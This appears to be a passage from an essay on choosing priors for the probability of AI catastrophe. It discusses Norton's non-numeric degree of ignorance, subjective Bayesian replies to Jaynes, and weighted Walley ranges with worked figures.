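Norton thinks the mistake was to represent complete ignorance by probabilities at all. In his view, the principle of indifference and the idea of invariance are almost platitudes, and they produce contradictions only because people also assume that degrees of belief must add up to 1.

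He explains his alternative with two codebooks. You are about to receive a numbered message about land and sea, and you have no idea which claims about them are true. In one book, message 6 means "sea", and in the other it means "not sea". You learn that you have been using the wrong book. If you knew nothing, this should not change your confidence in message 6, so "sea" and "not sea" deserve the same degree of belief.

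Norton adds that a claim can't deserve less belief than a more specific claim that implies it. He uses this to show that every claim that could be either true or false gets the same degree of belief, which he calls *I*. This degree isn't a number and doesn't add up like one. "Catastrophe", "good outcome" and "little change" each get *I*, and so does "good outcome or little change". Both lists of futures therefore lead to the same belief about catastrophe.

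It is a neat solution, but we can do very little with it. "AI causes a catastrophe this century" and "AI causes a catastrophe on a Tuesday in 2087" both get *I*. Almost everyone thinks the first is more likely, so almost nobody is completely ignorant about AI in Norton's sense. He acknowledges that *I* can't be updated in the Bayesian way, and nobody could multiply it by a number of lives to decide how much to spend on safety. He does think it is useful for reasoning about certain physical systems whose behaviour nothing determines in advance.

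Norton doesn't accept ranges of probability as a substitute. He objects that every member of such a range is still additive, while beliefs based on ignorance aren't. He allows equal probabilities when our ignorance is only partial and we know enough to identify the right list of possibilities. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, similarly distinguishes risk, where we have probabilities to work with, from uncertainty, where we don't. He calls coming to treat a claim as risky "a cognitive achievement", and complains that indifference principles trivialise it. Wagner's one in two is a good example of this.

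In *Why Not Bayes*, a chapter of a later book, Norton argues that there are no universal rules for inductive inference. That claim goes well beyond ignorance priors, and many Bayesians reject it. But invariance, maximum entropy and Walley's method all did best when we already knew something about the subject, as he would expect.

### The subjective Bayesian reply

Subjective Bayesians keep the rules of probability but give up on finding one correct prior. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) separates radical from moderate versions of this view. The Principal Principle ties credences to objective chances, so someone who knows a coin is fair should be 50% confident of heads. Radical subjective Bayesians reject this requirement, while moderate ones accept it but don't think they must also spread credence equally. A moderate must therefore give heads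 50%, but may start at 1%, 20% or 50% for AI catastrophe, where nobody knows the chance.

Jaynes attacked this kind of view, which he associated with the statistician Leonard Savage. He thought that if two people with the same information may hold different priors, their probabilities belong to psychology and have no place in applied statistics. But requiring them to hold the same prior doesn't determine which prior that should be. Jaynes could derive one when a problem had a known structure, and he conceded that his methods might not apply to every problem. His critics can accept his requirement and still not know what probability of AI catastrophe would satisfy it.

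Pettigrew (2021) argues in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* that, for many bodies of evidence, different people can rationally hold a wide range of credences, and that the range for a single person is narrower but still wide. On that view, the sceptics and concerned participants could all have been reasoning well, even though their medians were 0.12% and 20% after eight weeks of debate.

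One worry is that anyone can now defend any number by calling it her prior. Subjective Bayesians can reply that someone may be consistent but badly informed, and that we can criticise her information. If she starts at 0.1% because she thinks AI companies will always be able to switch their systems off, we can ask how she knows. If she says only that 0.1% is her prior, she has reported her opinion without giving any evidence about AI.

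The two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to. Jaynes accepted that a competent engineer's opinion about a machine is useful if it is based on calculations of stress and wear, but he wanted statisticians to use those calculations instead of the opinion. Someone who publishes a P(doom) can likewise state the knowledge and assumptions behind it.

### Which starting points survive

Walley's ranges and openly stated subjective priors are the most useful starting points for estimating the probability of AI catastrophe, and they are more useful when combined. Suppose someone is 90% confident that AI will affect humanity's survival as past inventions did, and 10% confident that it will behave like a successor species. Weighting Walley's ranges for the two classes by 90% and 10% gives a probability of catastrophe between 8.6% and 11.8%.

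If she raises the weight on successor species to 20%, the range becomes 17.1% to 21.6%, which doesn't overlap with the first range. The weight still affects the result far more than the small number of past cases does, so she should publish the weight and her reasons for it along with the result. Her critics can then argue about whether AI would compete with people for resources, or whether 12 is a fair count of successor species.

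The other proposals have narrower uses. Invariance can supply a prior for a rate or a physical measurement when we know which changes would leave the problem the same, and preferably the record includes some events. Maximum entropy is a reasonable way to fill the gaps once people agree on a list of possible outcomes and have some figures. A preference for simplicity can break ties between hypotheses that fit the same data, if we can defend the language we measure simplicity in. None of these conditions holds for the bare question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century.

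An equal split can still be a good prior when there is a reason for using that particular list of possibilities, as in Alexander's example of the two bins, where the labels are arbitrary. Without such a reason, someone who wants to say only that she has no evidence would do better to use Norton's *I* or the full range from 0 to 1. Neither will help her make a decision, but other people won't mistake either for an estimate of the risk.
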